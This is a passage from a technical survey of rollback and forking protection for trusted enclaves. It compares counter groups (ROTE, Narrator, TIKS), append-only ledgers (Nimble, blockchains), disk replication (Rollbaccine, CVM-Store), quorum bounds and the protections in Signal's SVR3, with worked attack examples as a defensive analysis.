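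The size of the group, n, follows in three steps. An update has to succeed while u members are silent, so the quorum q can be at most n − u. A later reading can miss u members as well, and in the worst case they are u different ones. The members that took part in both operations then number at least

n − 2u.

Of these, f may hide the new value, so one more is needed to report it truthfully. Setting n − 2u equal to f + 1 gives

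n = f + 2u + 1 and q = n − u = f + u + 1.

With f = 1 and u = 1, a group needs four members and a quorum of three. Suppose an update raises the version number to 6 and reaches members 1, 2 and 3 while member 4 is cut off. Later, member 1 is down and the machine that made the update restarts with an old file marked 5. Member 4 reports 5 because it missed the update. Member 3 has a broken processor and falsely reports 5. Member 2 reports 6. The restarted machine uses the highest value, 6, and rejects the file.

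Tolerating one more unreachable member costs two machines, while tolerating one more broken processor costs only one. If no processor is ever broken, the formula gives 2u + 1, the size of an ordinary group that decides by majority. (The formula describes what this protocol needs, and is not a general minimum for every design.)

### ROTE's speed and its guarantee

On a local network, Matetic and colleagues found that saving a state took 1 to 2 milliseconds longer than without protection, a much smaller delay than any hardware counter adds. In simulated groups of up to 20 machines, operations took no more than about 3 milliseconds. For two to six machines in different parts of the world, they took between 200 and 1,400 milliseconds, so a widely spread group can be slower than the TPM it replaces.

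According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting all participating machines to their initial state. The operator cannot set a single account back by a day, because the other machines store its counter. Wiping the whole group's memory would restart everything from nothing, which customers could hardly overlook. The claim assumes that a trusted administrator sets up the group, since an operator who could create two groups at the outset would have two sets of counters.

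Niu and colleagues later found a flaw in the restart protocol that lets an attacker set up two parallel systems and use them for both rollback and forking. In their repair, a member that receives a request for new session keys first checks with the other members that it itself still belongs to the group. Without this check, old instances that the group has dropped could plausibly accept one another and carry on as a second group. Anyone relying on ROTE's guarantee should therefore ask whether the implementation includes this repair.

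A second weakness is that ROTE raises the counter before the enclave seals its state, so even without an attacker, a crash between the two writes can still leave an application unable to recover. Moving the counter to other machines makes it faster but does not change the order of the writes.

### Narrator: a hash in place of a number

Narrator combines ROTE's group with Memoir's idea. The group stores a hash for each application, which identifies one state and one request, where ROTE stores a number. When a request arrives:

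1. The application enclave seals its current state to disk, together with the request, any random numbers that the request will use, and the previous hash.
2. It computes a new hash over the state, the request and the random numbers, and passes it to the group's member on its own machine.
3. That member seals its own record and sends the new hash to the others in two rounds, much as in ROTE. Each round needs answers from a majority.
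4. Only now does the application execute the request and release the result.

The application can recover whenever the power fails. If the group has already stored the new hash, the restarted application finds the matching file on disk, executes the recorded request again and gets the same result. If the group still has the previous hash, the application resumes from the previous file. The file has to include the random numbers because otherwise the application could draw new ones after a restart.

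Niu and colleagues considered but rejected executing each request before recording it, because an operator could then send one request after another to the same state, stop the enclave each time before it recorded anything, and measure how long it took or how large its encrypted output was. For a PIN guard, such measurements might reveal the right PIN without using up any guesses.

Narrator assumes that no processor is broken. It needs 2f + 1 members to tolerate f that are down or still restarting, the same number that ROTE needs when no processor is broken. Where ROTE relies on an administrator, Narrator uses a blockchain once, at the start, to ensure that only one group is created.

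Niu and colleagues compared the methods using a state of 10 kilobytes and groups of five:

| Method | Time per update | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| TPM counter | 12.24 ms | 81 |
| ROTE | 4.32 ms | 231 |
| Narrator, basic version | similar to ROTE | 231 |
| Narrator, batches of 60 | slightly longer | 5,880 |

The optimised version handles about 25 times as many updates as ROTE and 73 times as many as the TPM. Nearly all of this gain comes from batching, in which a member sends many applications' requests through the group as one. With batches of ten, throughput drops to 1,730. The optimised version also merges the second round of one update with the first round of the next. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that ROTE could adopt batching directly, so Narrator's more lasting advantage is that its applications can recover from a badly timed crash.

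Group size and distance both add delay. On a local network, an update took 3.9 milliseconds with three members and 5.9 with eleven, while a read took 1.3 and 5.4. Over a simulated connection with a 20-millisecond round trip, updates took 44 to 51 milliseconds and reads took 21 to 26. Most of that was network delay, since an update needs two round trips and a read needs one. The tests ran on four desktop computers, so the larger groups had several members on one machine. The researchers did not build the blockchain step.

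Because of these delays, Niu and colleagues advise cloud providers to place all members in one data centre, but a power cut to the whole data centre would then stop the group permanently. A member that restarts needs answers from f + 1 members that are working normally, and if more than f are down at the same time, none of them can complete its restart. After such a power cut, no application that depends on the group could prove that its files are current. Niu and colleagues do not count this as an attack, because customers would notice it and no enclave would run from old state. A customer who must not lose the data still has reason to ask whether the members share a power supply.

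### TIKS: storing the values themselves

*Engraft* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) has the narrower aim of running Raft, the replication protocol that Signal also uses, inside enclaves. A Raft member has to remember the current term (the number of the latest election period) and whom it voted for, so that it does not vote twice. Because these values are tiny, Engraft's storage system, TIKS, keeps the values themselves, each with a version number, in the memory of 2f + 1 enclaves.

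An update again takes two rounds, which Wang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying a Rollback-Prevention Protocol for TEEs*, set out in detail:

1. The member enters the new value in its own store and sends it to the others in a Store message.
2. Each of them accepts the value if its version number is higher than the one it holds, and replies. With f replies, a majority has the value, counting the sender.
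3. The sender then sends a ConfirmStore message to those that replied. A member confirms only if it answered the Store message and still holds the identical entry. With f confirmations, the update is complete.

After a crash, a member collects the stores of f + 1 others and takes the newest version of each value. It writes its own values back to the group, again in two rounds, before it resumes work.

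The protected value never has to match a file on disk, so a crash cannot leave a counter and a file mismatched. But every member holds a copy of everything in memory, so this approach suits a vote or a guess count much better than a large database. Wang and colleagues report that Engraft as a whole performs comparably to Braft, the ordinary Raft software they built it on.

A member may still find two values with the same version number when it recovers. Suppose it has safely stored version 6 and crashes while storing version 7, which has reached only a few other members. After restarting, it may not hear from any of those, so it resumes from version 6 and begins to store a different version 7. If it crashes again, it may find both values. TIKS leaves the choice between them to the application, and Engraft leaves it to the Raft leader. Narrator adds a second number that increases with each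 recovery, which settles most such cases. If two hashes still tie, the member refuses to recover.

### What the proof of TIKS covers

ROTE's designers had analysed its security, yet its flaw went unnoticed for years, which is a good reason to want a computer-checked proof. In 2024, Wang and colleagues produced one for TIKS with Ivy, a tool for verifying distributed protocols. The user describes the protocol as a set of actions, such as "send a Store message" or "crash", that can happen in any order. The user also supplies invariants, which are statements that must always be true, and Ivy checks that no action can break them.

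The central invariant is that once a member has successfully stored a version, every majority without crashed members includes at least one member that has this version. A member recovering from such a majority therefore never ends up with a version older than the last one it completed. The model lets the network drop, duplicate and reorder messages, and lets members crash at any time as long as a majority stays up. Ivy checked the proof in 30 seconds on a desktop computer. It takes 2.8 seconds for Multi-Paxos, a well-known replication protocol, but that proof does not model crashes and recovery.

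Wang and colleagues had to simplify the protocol to prove this much. They removed the values and kept only the version numbers, so the proof does not cover the case where two different values have the same number. They also reversed two recovery steps, so a member writes its latest version back before it rebuilds its store. The most significant change is that a recovering member in the model reads the memories of a majority directly, all at once. In the real protocol, it sends requests and receives replies at different times, and other members may crash or change their stores in between.

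The paper argues that these changes preserve the core of the protocol. This is convincing for updates but less so for recovery, because the attack on ROTE exploited the restart protocol, and the model leaves out the messages exchanged during recovery. The proof also covers only safety, so it does not show that a recovering member will eventually finish. It applies to the protocol, not the program that implements it.

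### Deciding what to put behind a counter

A shared counter adds one or two rounds of messages to every update it protects, so the overhead depends on how often the protected state changes. Chimera, by Liu and colleagues, reduces this overhead for groups that already replicate their data. It uses a counter only for each member's record of its own votes and the current election period, which belongs to that member alone and changes only when the group elects a new leader. The transaction log grows constantly, but other members also hold every entry, so a restarted member recovers the log from them.

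An auditor can apply the same distinction to each piece of state. A guess count or an account balance changes with every request, so the enclave must run the extra rounds each time. Protecting a signing key that the enclave replaces once a month adds almost no overhead, and even a slow TPM would be fast enough, provided that something else prevents a second instance.

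## Recording state in an append-only ledger

A counter that stands at 6 shows that a sixth version exists, but it does not identify that version. This is how an operator could collect two different files that were both marked 6. An append-only ledger closes the gap by tying each version number to one particular state. Each entry contains a digest (a hash of the saved state) and a hash of the entry before it. If d6 is the digest of version 6, the sixth entry is

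e6 = (H(e5), d6).

Changing any earlier entry changes its hash and breaks every link after it, so anyone who has the genuine latest entry, called the tail, can check the whole history. Narrator also stores a hash instead of a number, but only the latest one for each application. A ledger keeps the earlier ones too, so a customer or an auditor can look up which state was current at version 3 and confirm that version 4 followed it.

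The history is also useful to honest administrators, who sometimes need to return to an earlier version, for example when a new release keeps crashing. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can go wrong if a system seals only its current state. When the administrator asks the storage for a list of earlier releases, an attacker who controls the storage can return an outdated list with its genuine old seal. That list may still include a release that the company has since withdrawn because of a security hole.

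Rebound puts the history and the list of permitted versions under the latest seal. Going back to version 3, for example, means adding a version 7 with the old content and a record of who ordered the change and why. A separate attested service writes this record, because an application that kept its own log could leave out or reorder entries. In tests on a software release pipeline, Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the time for complex ones.

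### Nimble's endorsers

A hash chain alone does not prevent rollback, because an operator who stores the ledger can cut off the newest entries and present the shorter chain, in which every link is still valid. To detect the missing entries, the client needs a trustworthy statement of where the chain ends.

In Nimble, which Angel and colleagues designed as a service that a cloud provider would run for its customers' enclaves, this statement comes from small enclaves called endorsers. The system has three parts:

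- Ordinary cloud storage holds every entry of every ledger.
- The endorsers hold only the tail of each ledger and its position, and they hold these only in memory.
- Coordinators carry requests between the clients, the storage and the endorsers, and keep no state of their own.

Clients have to trust only the endorsers. Each endorser creates a signing key when it starts, and its attestation shows that the key belongs to a genuine endorser. It accepts a new entry only if the requested position is exactly one higher than the position it holds. It then computes the new tail, discards the old one and signs the result. It has no command for going back. If the operator restarts an endorser, the tails and the key are both gone, and the new key is not on the group's list. (The operator can replace endorsers through a separate procedure that hands the tails over to a new group.)

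A client accepts an answer only with a receipt, which is a set of signatures on that same answer from a majority of the endorsers. Any two majorities share an endorser. Since no endorser can roll back its state, the shared one has already applied the earlier update when it signs the later answer.

Nimble's trusted code has about 2,300 lines, compared with about 55,500 for CCF, a Microsoft framework that runs a complete replication protocol inside enclaves. Nimble's can be this small because a dishonest provider can always refuse service anyway. Angel and colleagues therefore left the code that keeps the service available outside the enclaves and protected only the code that prevents stale answers. The endorsers don't need a replication protocol among themselves either, because the storage service has already ordered the entries and a coordinator resends any that an endorser missed. Angel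 and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol with Dafny, a tool for computer-checked proofs.

### Updating and reading

Suppose an application, itself an enclave, wants to replace its state with a new state S′. Its ledger has the label ℓ, its latest entry is at position c, and it has a signing key sk that nobody else holds. To update:

1. The application signs the label, the new state and the next position: σ = Sign(sk, (ℓ, S′, c + 1)).
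2. It sends the block (S′, σ) to Nimble with an expected index of c + 1, the position that the entry should take.
3. A coordinator adds the block to the storage and then passes it to the endorsers. Each endorser compares the expected index with its own position, appends the block and signs.
4. If the application gets a valid receipt, it raises c by one and can release the result. Otherwise it runs the read procedure to find out where the ledger stands.

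To read its state, for example after a restart:

1. The application draws a random nonce and asks for the latest entry.
2. The endorsers sign the tail, its position i and the nonce. The coordinator returns their signatures with the block (S, σ).
3. The application checks that a majority signed this block, this position and this nonce.
4. It checks that σ is its own signature on (ℓ, S, i).
5. If both checks pass, it uses S and sets c to i. If either fails, it stops and reports a rollback.

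After a restart, the application has to recover the key sk by unsealing it or through key release. Rollback doesn't threaten sk because it never changes.

### One rollback attempt, step by step

Suppose an account's fifth ledger entry records a balance of 100 and its sixth records 0. The operator restarts the application and wants it to load the earlier balance of 100.

Returning entry 5 with a receipt from an earlier read fails, because that receipt contains a different nonce. Asking the endorsers for a new receipt does not help, since they will sign only entry 6. But the operator can also write to the ledger. The endorsers do not check the application's signature, so they will accept a second copy of the old block:

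1. The operator submits the block from entry 5, with its original signature and an expected index of 7.
2. The endorsers are at position 6, so they append the copy as entry 7.
3. The application restarts and sends a nonce. A majority signs the copy, position 7 and the nonce, so the receipt is valid.
4. The application checks σ against (ℓ, 100, 7). It originally made this signature for (ℓ, 100, 5), so the check fails and the application stops.

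The account is now out of service, but no enclave has run from the old balance.

The expected index also restricts clones. Suppose two instances of the application are at position 6 and submit different entries for position 7. Each endorser accepts only one entry at that position, so at most one instance can collect a majority of signatures. The other has to read the ledger before it can continue. As with a counter, this check does not stop a clone that only answers queries, unless the application runs the read procedure before each answer.

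### Repairing a crash between two writes

Many applications have too much state to put in a ledger. They can keep the state in ordinary storage and append only its digest, but then a crash can again happen between the two writes.

Angel and colleagues have the application write to storage before the ledger, and save the next position and the signature along with the state. Storage can then be at most one version ahead of the ledger. If the application restarts and finds version 6 in storage but only five entries in the ledger, it treats this as a crash between the two writes, checks the signature and appends the missing digest. If the original append request was only delayed and arrives later, the endorsers still apply only one of the two requests, because both have the same expected index.

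The operator can still collect two files marked 6 by cutting the power, one that pays Alice and one that pays Bob, but only one digest can become entry 6. If the ledger records the digest of Bob's file, Alice's file does not match and the application rejects it. Because the operator can choose which digest the ledger records, the application must not release any result until it has the receipt.

As with Narrator, the service stops permanently if a crash wipes the memory of most members. Customers can prepare by periodically saving copies of their ledgers' tails. They can then ask the provider for a new instance that starts from the most recent copy anyone has, although that copy may lack the latest updates. The provider cannot do this without the customer's agreement.

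### How fast Nimble is

Angel and colleagues tested Nimble on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They placed three endorsers in separate zones, so that losing a whole data centre would still leave a majority. These are the results with AMD's confidential virtual machines:

| Storage behind Nimble | Operation | Requests per second | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory, single copy | Append or read | about 50,000 | under 2.5 ms |
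| Azure Table, replicated across regions | Read | about 50,000 | under 3 ms |
| Azure Table, replicated across regions | Append | about 2,600 | 30–40 ms |

The paper's introduction rounds the last row to 3,000 writes a second at 30 milliseconds. The first row is a best case because it uses a store with a single copy, which loses the ledger if it fails. In that setup, the endorsers' signatures limit the speed. With Azure Table, storage limits the speed of appends, and the slowest appends took up to two seconds. Reads remain fast because the endorsers keep the latest entry itself in memory, so the coordinator does not have to fetch it from storage.

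Adapting HDFS, an existing file system for large-scale data analysis, to use Nimble took three person-months. To save time, the adapted version appends one entry per 100 operations, so a rollback can undo tens of milliseconds of work when the system is running at full speed. Some file operations took two or three times as long as before, but most complete analysis jobs took about the same time.

Chu and colleagues object that this batching breaks a guarantee, because HDFS has already confirmed some of those operations as permanently stored. When they set the batch size to one, throughput fell to fewer than 100 operations a second, mainly because of the time spent on signatures. A ledger's usable speed therefore depends heavily on how often the application has to append.

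### Using a public blockchain as the ledger

Nimble's customers depend on a group of enclaves that one provider runs. A public blockchain can serve as a ledger without such a group because many independent parties maintain it. *Giving State to the Stateless* (Kaptchuk, Green and Miers) showed that a trusted device with no permanent storage can carry out computations that need state if it has access to a public ledger, even if only through a malicious host computer.

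Wilde and colleagues describe some systems in which the enclave writes hashes of its old and new states to the chain. The chain accepts the update only if the old hash matches the latest one on record, so two clones that start from the same state cannot both advance.

The first drawback is speed. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every 10 minutes. An enclave that waits for each update to appear on the chain before it starts the next can make at most about 7,200 updates a day on Ethereum, or about 144 on Bitcoin. At 30 to 40 milliseconds per append, Nimble would complete 7,200 updates in under five minutes.

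The second is that agreement on Bitcoin and similar chains is only probabilistic. Two valid blocks can appear at the same height, and the network needs time to settle on one branch. Wilde and colleagues give the example of BITE, which uses enclaves to answer Bitcoin users' balance queries. Suppose the chain splits and only one branch contains a user's latest payment. An operator can run two clones of the enclave and feed each a different branch, so the balance the user sees depends on which clone answers. Narrator has a similar weakness at setup, because a split in the blockchain it relies on could let an operator register two members on the same machine.

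If every answer includes the block's hash as well as its height, a client can tell which branch the answer came from. Another remedy is a ledger with final agreement, where another branch can never replace a confirmed entry. CCF provides this and is much faster than a public chain, but it admits only approved participants and requires trusting much more code.

### An operator who shows an old chain

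The third drawback is that the enclave sees the blockchain only through the operator, who can withhold the newest blocks. The shortened chain is still valid, just as an old sealed file is. An enclave can connect to several blockchain nodes, but this helps only if it can reach at least one honest node. Clients can also state a range of acceptable block heights in each query, as the platform TERNOA allows. Wilde and colleagues point out that the operator can still withhold a recent transaction as long as the enclave's view stays within that range.

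*Ekiden* (2018), a design for running blockchain programs in enclaves, offers a stronger test called proof of publication. The enclave stores a recent block as a checkpoint. It gives the operator a message and a limited time to return a series of new blocks that build on the checkpoint and include the message. On a chain that uses mining, producing a block requires an enormous number of hash computations, which an operator forging a private chain has to do alone. For an attacker with a quarter of the network's computing power, *Ekiden* gives settings under which a forgery takes an expected 2^112 hashes and the enclave wrongly rejects an honest proof about once in 500,000 attempts. If the message contains a new random number, the block that includes it must be newer than the request, so the number works like the nonce in Nimble.

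The time limit requires a clock that the operator cannot slow down. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) uses the chain as the clock by having the enclave count how many blocks follow a given one. The enclave's checkpoint only moves forward, so the enclave rejects any view older than one it has already seen. The operator can still keep the enclave at its current view by supplying no new blocks. If the enclave reloads its checkpoint from a sealed file after a restart, the operator can also roll the checkpoint back by supplying an older file, and the enclave will accept the older view again.

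### Rollbaccine: copying the disk

Nimble and blockchains protect only programs that call them at the right moments, which excludes much of the software that people move into confidential virtual machines. The PostgreSQL database, for instance, has 1.3 million lines of code, which Chu and colleagues consider too many to adapt by hand.

Rollbaccine (2025) protects the disk and leaves the program unchanged. It is a Linux kernel module that sits below the file system and copies every write to one or more backup machines, which also run in enclaves. The backups hold the data itself, so Rollbaccine does not use a ledger for it.

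An ordinary disk does not guarantee that every write survives a power cut. A program that needs this guarantee calls a function such as fsync, which waits until the data is safely stored. Rollbaccine completes an fsync only after the backups have received the write being synced and all earlier writes. It copies everything else in the background, because waiting for every write to be copied would be slow.

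After a crash, the restarted machine fetches hashes of the latest disk contents from a backup. It checks its own disk against them and replaces every block that does not match. A rollback attack then has the same effect on the program as an ordinary power cut.

The only writes still open to attack are those the program has not yet forced to disk, which a power cut could also destroy. Some programs cannot safely lose even these. Chu and colleagues describe a PIN guard that records each wrong guess but never calls fsync. The operator can crash the machine after every guess, before the new count reaches the disk, and so get unlimited guesses without presenting old data. An auditor therefore still has to check that an unmodified program calls fsync before it releases a result.

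The default setup has one backup. If the operator controls both machines and erases or rolls back both disks, the program cannot recover, but it will not start from old data. A backup with a second cloud provider would let the program recover even if the first provider is malicious. In a test between Azure and Google's cloud, each round trip to the backup took 23 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 milliseconds within Azure.

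The overhead depends mostly on how often a program calls fsync. PostgreSQL lost 15% of its throughput, and the overhead was at most 19% in all but one of the application tests. The exception, a simulated mail server that calls fsync every four operations, lost 71% of its throughput, and its operations took 2.7 times as long. During recovery, checking a 600-gigabyte disk took about six and a half minutes, and replacing its entire contents took another 32 minutes.

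### CVM-Store: committing in epochs

CVM-Store (October 2026), by Sommer and colleagues, reduces the overhead by protecting many writes at once. Unlike Rollbaccine, which works with unmodified programs, it requires developers to replace ordinary file operations with calls to its library, which offers a key-value store, a log, and write-once files.

The library numbers every stored item with a local counter, which requires no network traffic. It groups the writes into epochs, and each epoch needs only one message to a trusted counter service outside the machine. In the safest setting, an epoch ends as follows:

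1. CVM-Store takes a snapshot of its index of everything stored and reserves the next number for it.
2. It writes the encrypted snapshot to disk next to the previous one.
3. It sends the number to the counter service, which accepts it only if it is higher than the one on record.
4. It makes the new snapshot the current one.

After a restart, CVM-Store compares the number on the disk with the one at the service and rejects a disk that has fallen behind.

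An operator can undo everything since the last commit by crashing the machine. This is at most one epoch if CVM-Store holds back new writes during a commit, and up to two if it lets them continue. Sommer and colleagues measured the overhead of holding back writes, with a simulated delay of 5 milliseconds for each round trip to the service. The overhead was 7 to 10% when committing after every operation, and fell to about 2.5% for files and logs with epochs of 281 milliseconds, the longest they tried.

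The right epoch length depends on what a program reveals before it commits. A PIN guard should commit before every answer, while a program that saves one large file every few minutes can commit after each file with almost no extra overhead. CVM-Store is designed for large files. It saved a 105-gigabyte checkpoint of a language model at about 6.5 gigabytes a second, as fast as an ordinary Linux file system, while Rollbaccine reached 5.6. On a mail workload with many small files, CVM-Store reached only 29% of the ordinary file system's speed.

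CVM-Store relies on the counter service being correct, so someone still has to build that service with a system such as ROTE or Nimble. The service stores a number rather than a hash, so an auditor should check that a snapshot left by a crash can never have the same number as a later one. Otherwise, the operator might be able to swap them.

To keep out clones, CVM-Store requires the customer's trusted party to resend the storage keys after every restart. That party must be reachable after every crash and, before admitting a new instance, must ensure that the previous one can no longer use the counter service.

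## Choosing the number of members and the quorum size

Counter services and ledgers such as ROTE and Nimble are themselves groups of enclaves. Each group needs a set number of members and a quorum, which is the number of members that must acknowledge an update before it counts. A simple majority of 2f + 1 members is not a large enough quorum if one of them can return to an earlier state.

### Two leaders in one term

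In Raft, a candidate needs votes from a majority to become leader for a term, and each member saves its term and vote so that it does not vote twice in the same term. As a result, no two members can win the same term, a guarantee that Liu and colleagues call election safety.

Suppose A, B and C are in term 4 and each has nine entries in its log. The operator cuts the connection between A and C. A and C both stand for election in term 5, and each votes for itself.

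1. A asks B for its vote. B seals the record "term 5, voted for A" and replies. A now has two of three votes and becomes leader.
2. A proposes "pay 100 to Alice" as entry 10. B stores it, so a majority has it, and the client receives a confirmation.
3. The operator stops B and restarts it from the file that B sealed in term 4.
4. C asks B for its vote in term 5. B finds no record of a vote in that term and votes for C, which also becomes leader of term 5.
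5. C proposes "pay 100 to Bob" as entry 10. B stores this as well, and a second client receives a confirmation.

The members may not detect the conflict even after the operator restores the connection. Raft identifies an entry by its position and term, and both payments are entry 10 of term 5. Entries with the same position and term are guaranteed to have the same content only if each term has a single leader.

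### Why three members cannot survive one rollback

A cleverer protocol would not solve this. A post on Decentralized Thoughts, a blog about distributed computing, shows that no protocol can guarantee agreement if the operator can roll back f members and f is at least n/3. The proof adapts a 1988 result about Byzantine members. It has five premises:

- The group must reach a decision even if f members never answer.
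- The network is partially synchronous: it may delay messages for an unknown time before it becomes reliable. Until then, nobody can distinguish a slow member from a crashed one.
- The operator can block the messages of up to f members and return those members to their initial state, but cannot change their code.
- A member has no trusted place to record that it has run before, and the others accept it as the same member after a restart.
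- The operator can obtain two different inputs, for example from two clients who want different things.

In a group with n = 3 and f = 1, the operator controls B, and the network delays all messages between A and C. A's input is 1 and C's is 0.

1. The operator starts B, gives it the input 1 and lets it communicate only with A.
2. A hears nothing from C. Since C may have crashed, A cannot wait for it. Both members that are answering have the input 1, so A decides 1.
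3. The operator returns B to its initial state, gives it the input 0 and lets it communicate only with C.
4. C hears nothing from A and decides 0 for the same reason.

A and C have now decided differently, although all three members ran the right code throughout. The argument works for any group of up to 3f members, because the operator can divide the group into three sets of at most f members and use one in place of B.

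The argument fails with 3f + 1 members. For example, if a group of four requires three answers, any two sets of three share at least two members, and the operator can roll back only one of them.

Every defence has to accept this bound or remove one of its premises:

- Some protocols accept it and use 3f + 1 members. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this made a Raft system about 10% slower in small groups and about 20% slower at f = 20, where the group grows from 41 members to 61.
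- A trusted counter lets B discover that it has run before. If a group of enclaves keeps the counter, that group needs enough members of its own. ROTE's formula also gives 3f + 1 if up to f of its members may both lie and fall silent.
- With ephemeral identities, B has a new key after each restart, so C does not accept its second run as an answer from a member. A group of 2f + 1 is then enough, provided that everyone agrees on the valid keys and at least f + 1 members stay up.
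- A group that is allowed to stop can let A wait for C. It then loses its guarantee of progress but stays consistent.

Guaranteed delivery times would also prevent the attack, because A and C would receive each other's messages before deciding. But the operator controls the network, so nobody can guarantee delivery times.

### Quorums that grow after restarts

Treating every restarted member as Byzantine is safe but more cautious than necessary. A Byzantine member can send false messages at any time, while a correct enclave can hold old state only after a restart, and it can detect that it has just run its startup code. The restart-rollback model, which Dinis and colleagues published in 2023, uses this difference. A restarted member marks its replies as suspicious until it has compared its state with that of other members and fetched whatever it lacks.

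The model describes a group with four numbers:

- N is the number of members.
- M_R is the largest number of members that an attacker could roll back.
- F is the largest number that may be unreachable at one time.
- s is the number of suspicious replies in a particular operation.

An administrator sets M_R and F in advance, while s changes from one operation to the next.

An update counts as done when it has reached a write quorum of WQ members. At least one copy has to survive if the attacker rolls back M_R members, and the update has to succeed without the F unreachable ones. Therefore

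M_R < WQ ≤ N − F.

A later read has to find at least one member that still holds the update. N − WQ members may never have received it. The attacker may have rolled back others, but no more than s, because a rolled-back member must have restarted and marks its reply. The number also can't exceed M_R. The read quorum, RQ, has to be larger than these two groups together:

RQ > N − WQ + min(s, M_R).

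The reader then takes the newest version among the replies.

Dinis and colleagues give the example of ten members in four data centres. One provider runs two centres with two members each, and two other providers each run one centre with three members. Losing a data centre makes at most three members unreachable, so F = 3. The largest provider could roll back all four of its members, so M_R = 4.

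The write quorum can be anything from five to seven. With WQ = 7 and no recent restarts, s is 0 and the read quorum must exceed

10 − 7 + 0 = 3,

so four replies are enough. If four members have just restarted, s is 4 and the read quorum must exceed

10 − 7 + 4 = 7,

so the reader needs eight. Further restarts do not raise this number, since M_R is 4.

If one of the larger data centres is down at that moment, only seven members can answer, and reads have to wait because the three unmarked replies could come from the three members that missed the last update. The model allows such a delay when restarts and an outage coincide, which is how it can use fewer than 3f + 1 members.

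A smaller write quorum makes updates easier and reads harder. The model's formula for the minimum size,

N = max(M_R, F) + F + 1,

gives eight members for this example, but then a read after four restarts needs every one of them:

| Members | Write quorum | Read quorum, s = 0 | Read quorum, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Agreement protocols need the larger of the two quorums at each step, because a member has to check what it accepted earlier and record something new. In the group of ten with WQ = 7, each step needs seven replies normally and eight after four restarts. Two quorums of seven share at least four members, and the largest provider could roll back all four. But those four would mark their replies, so the later quorum would have to include eight members and would share at least five with the earlier one. The provider can roll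 back only four of those five.

Dinis and colleagues adapted Paxos, a widely used agreement protocol, by changing 24 lines of code and adding 28. They tested it with F = M_R = 2, which requires quorums of three, compared with five for a Byzantine protocol. The adapted version handled about 65,000 updates a second, as many as ordinary Paxos, while the Byzantine protocol handled about 20,000. No members restarted during these tests.

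However, their protocol for simple storage has a flaw that larger quorums alone do not address. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that a member can acknowledge an update, then restart and recover an older value before the update is complete, and the writer still counts its acknowledgement.

Keshavarzi and colleagues note that neither ROTE nor Engraft can guarantee that an update will finish, because the members that answered the first round may not all be available for the second.

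### Storing a value without agreeing on an order

Some groups only have to store the latest value of something, such as the hash of a customer's newest file. Researchers call this a register. Clients can read or overwrite it, and the members do not need to elect a leader or agree on a sequence of requests.

Keshavarzi and colleagues worked out exactly how many members a register needs, using three limits:

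- k is the number of faulty members, which crash for good, keep crashing forever or suffer a rollback.
- r is the number of these that suffer a rollback.
- b is the number of healthy members that restart at least once but keep their latest state and eventually stay up.

A register that always answers is possible if and only if

n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1.

For k = r = 2, this gives five members when b = 0 and seven when b = 2. A register with two Byzantine members needs 2k + r + 1 members, which is seven in both cases.

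The bound can be lower than the Byzantine one because an enclave that has restarted can exclude itself. In one version of the register, a restarted member continues to accept new values but never answers reads again. Writes go to n − k members and reads need k + 1 answers, so with n = 5 and k = 2, each involves three members. Any write quorum and read quorum share a member. Since that member answered the read, it has never restarted and still holds the value. A Byzantine member would not exclude itself, so the group needs more honest members to outvote it.

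Each healthy member that restarts leaves one fewer able to answer reads. If two of the five members are faulty and two others have restarted, only one can answer, and reads stop. Adding two members brings the number that can answer back to three. In general, this version needs 2k + b + 1 members.

If many healthy members will restart, the group needs fewer members when they keep their state on disk and answer reads after restarting. The quorums must then overlap in at least r + 1 members, so that at least one member in the overlap has not been rolled back. This takes 2k + r + 1 members, all of which must store their state. The formula contains a minimum because the designer can choose whichever version needs fewer members.

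The version that keeps everything in memory remains safe however many members restart or are rolled back, though it may stop responding. The version that reads from disk can return an old value if more than r members are rolled back. If the operator is the adversary, it may therefore be worth using more members and keeping the value in memory. Both versions need four message delays for a read or a write, while a Byzantine register can need eight for a read.

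A group of five can survive two rollbacks in the register model, even though this exceeds the n/3 bound, which Decentralized Thoughts extends to objects that clients can write only once. The results differ because the register model assumes that a member always knows it has restarted, whereas in the n/3 argument B's second start looks exactly like its first. A real enclave starts with empty memory both times, so something else has to distinguish a new group from a restarted member. An auditor should ask what that is and whether the operator can repeat the setup.

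### Rollback of running memory in Signal's SVR3

All of these designs assume that a rollback requires a restart, but an attacker with physical access may be able to roll back an enclave without restarting it. Connell and colleagues consider an attacker who puts a device between a server and its memory modules, saves the encrypted contents of a memory page, and later writes them back to the same place. The enclave keeps running, so it does not mark its replies as suspicious or create a new key.

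Signal's current recovery service, SVR3, keeps its guess counts in memory, and ordinary Raft would not protect them from this attack. Suppose the leader records a PIN guess as entry 10, the group confirms it, and the service evaluates the guess. The attacker then restores the leader's memory from before entry 10 and submits another PIN. The leader sends the new guess to the followers as entry 10 of the same term. Raft's followers do not compare the contents of the two entries, so they accept the new one, and the attacker can repeat this without limit.

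The first of the three protections SVR3 adds to Raft is a hash chain like a ledger's, with each entry's position and term included in its hash. A follower that already holds entry 10 calculates a different hash for the new guess and rejects it. But the attacker can still try to elect a leader from members that never received the original entry, together with a member whose memory has been rolled back.

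SVR3 therefore also requires larger quorums. If m is the number of members and s is now the number of members whose memory an attacker can roll back, the quorum is

⌊(m + s)/2⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Signal uses m = 7 and s = 2, so the quorum is ⌊9/2⌋ + 1 = 5. Two quorums of five share at least

5 + 5 − 7 = 3

members. If the attacker rolls back two of them, at least one still holds the original entry. The group continues to work after two crashes. An ordinary Raft group of seven has a quorum of four and survives three crashes, but two of its quorums may share only one member. To tolerate three crashes with s = 2, SVR3 would need nine members.

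The shared member must also refuse to give up what it holds. In Raft, a follower deletes entries that conflict with those of a newer leader, which is normally safe because the newer leader has every confirmed entry. After a rollback it may not. SVR3 therefore adds a promise round:

1. The leader sends an entry to the followers and waits until a quorum has it.
2. The leader marks the entry as promised and includes this in its next message.
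3. Each follower that receives the message marks the entry as promised too, and from then on refuses to delete it.
4. When a quorum has promised the entry, it counts as done, and the service can act on the guess.

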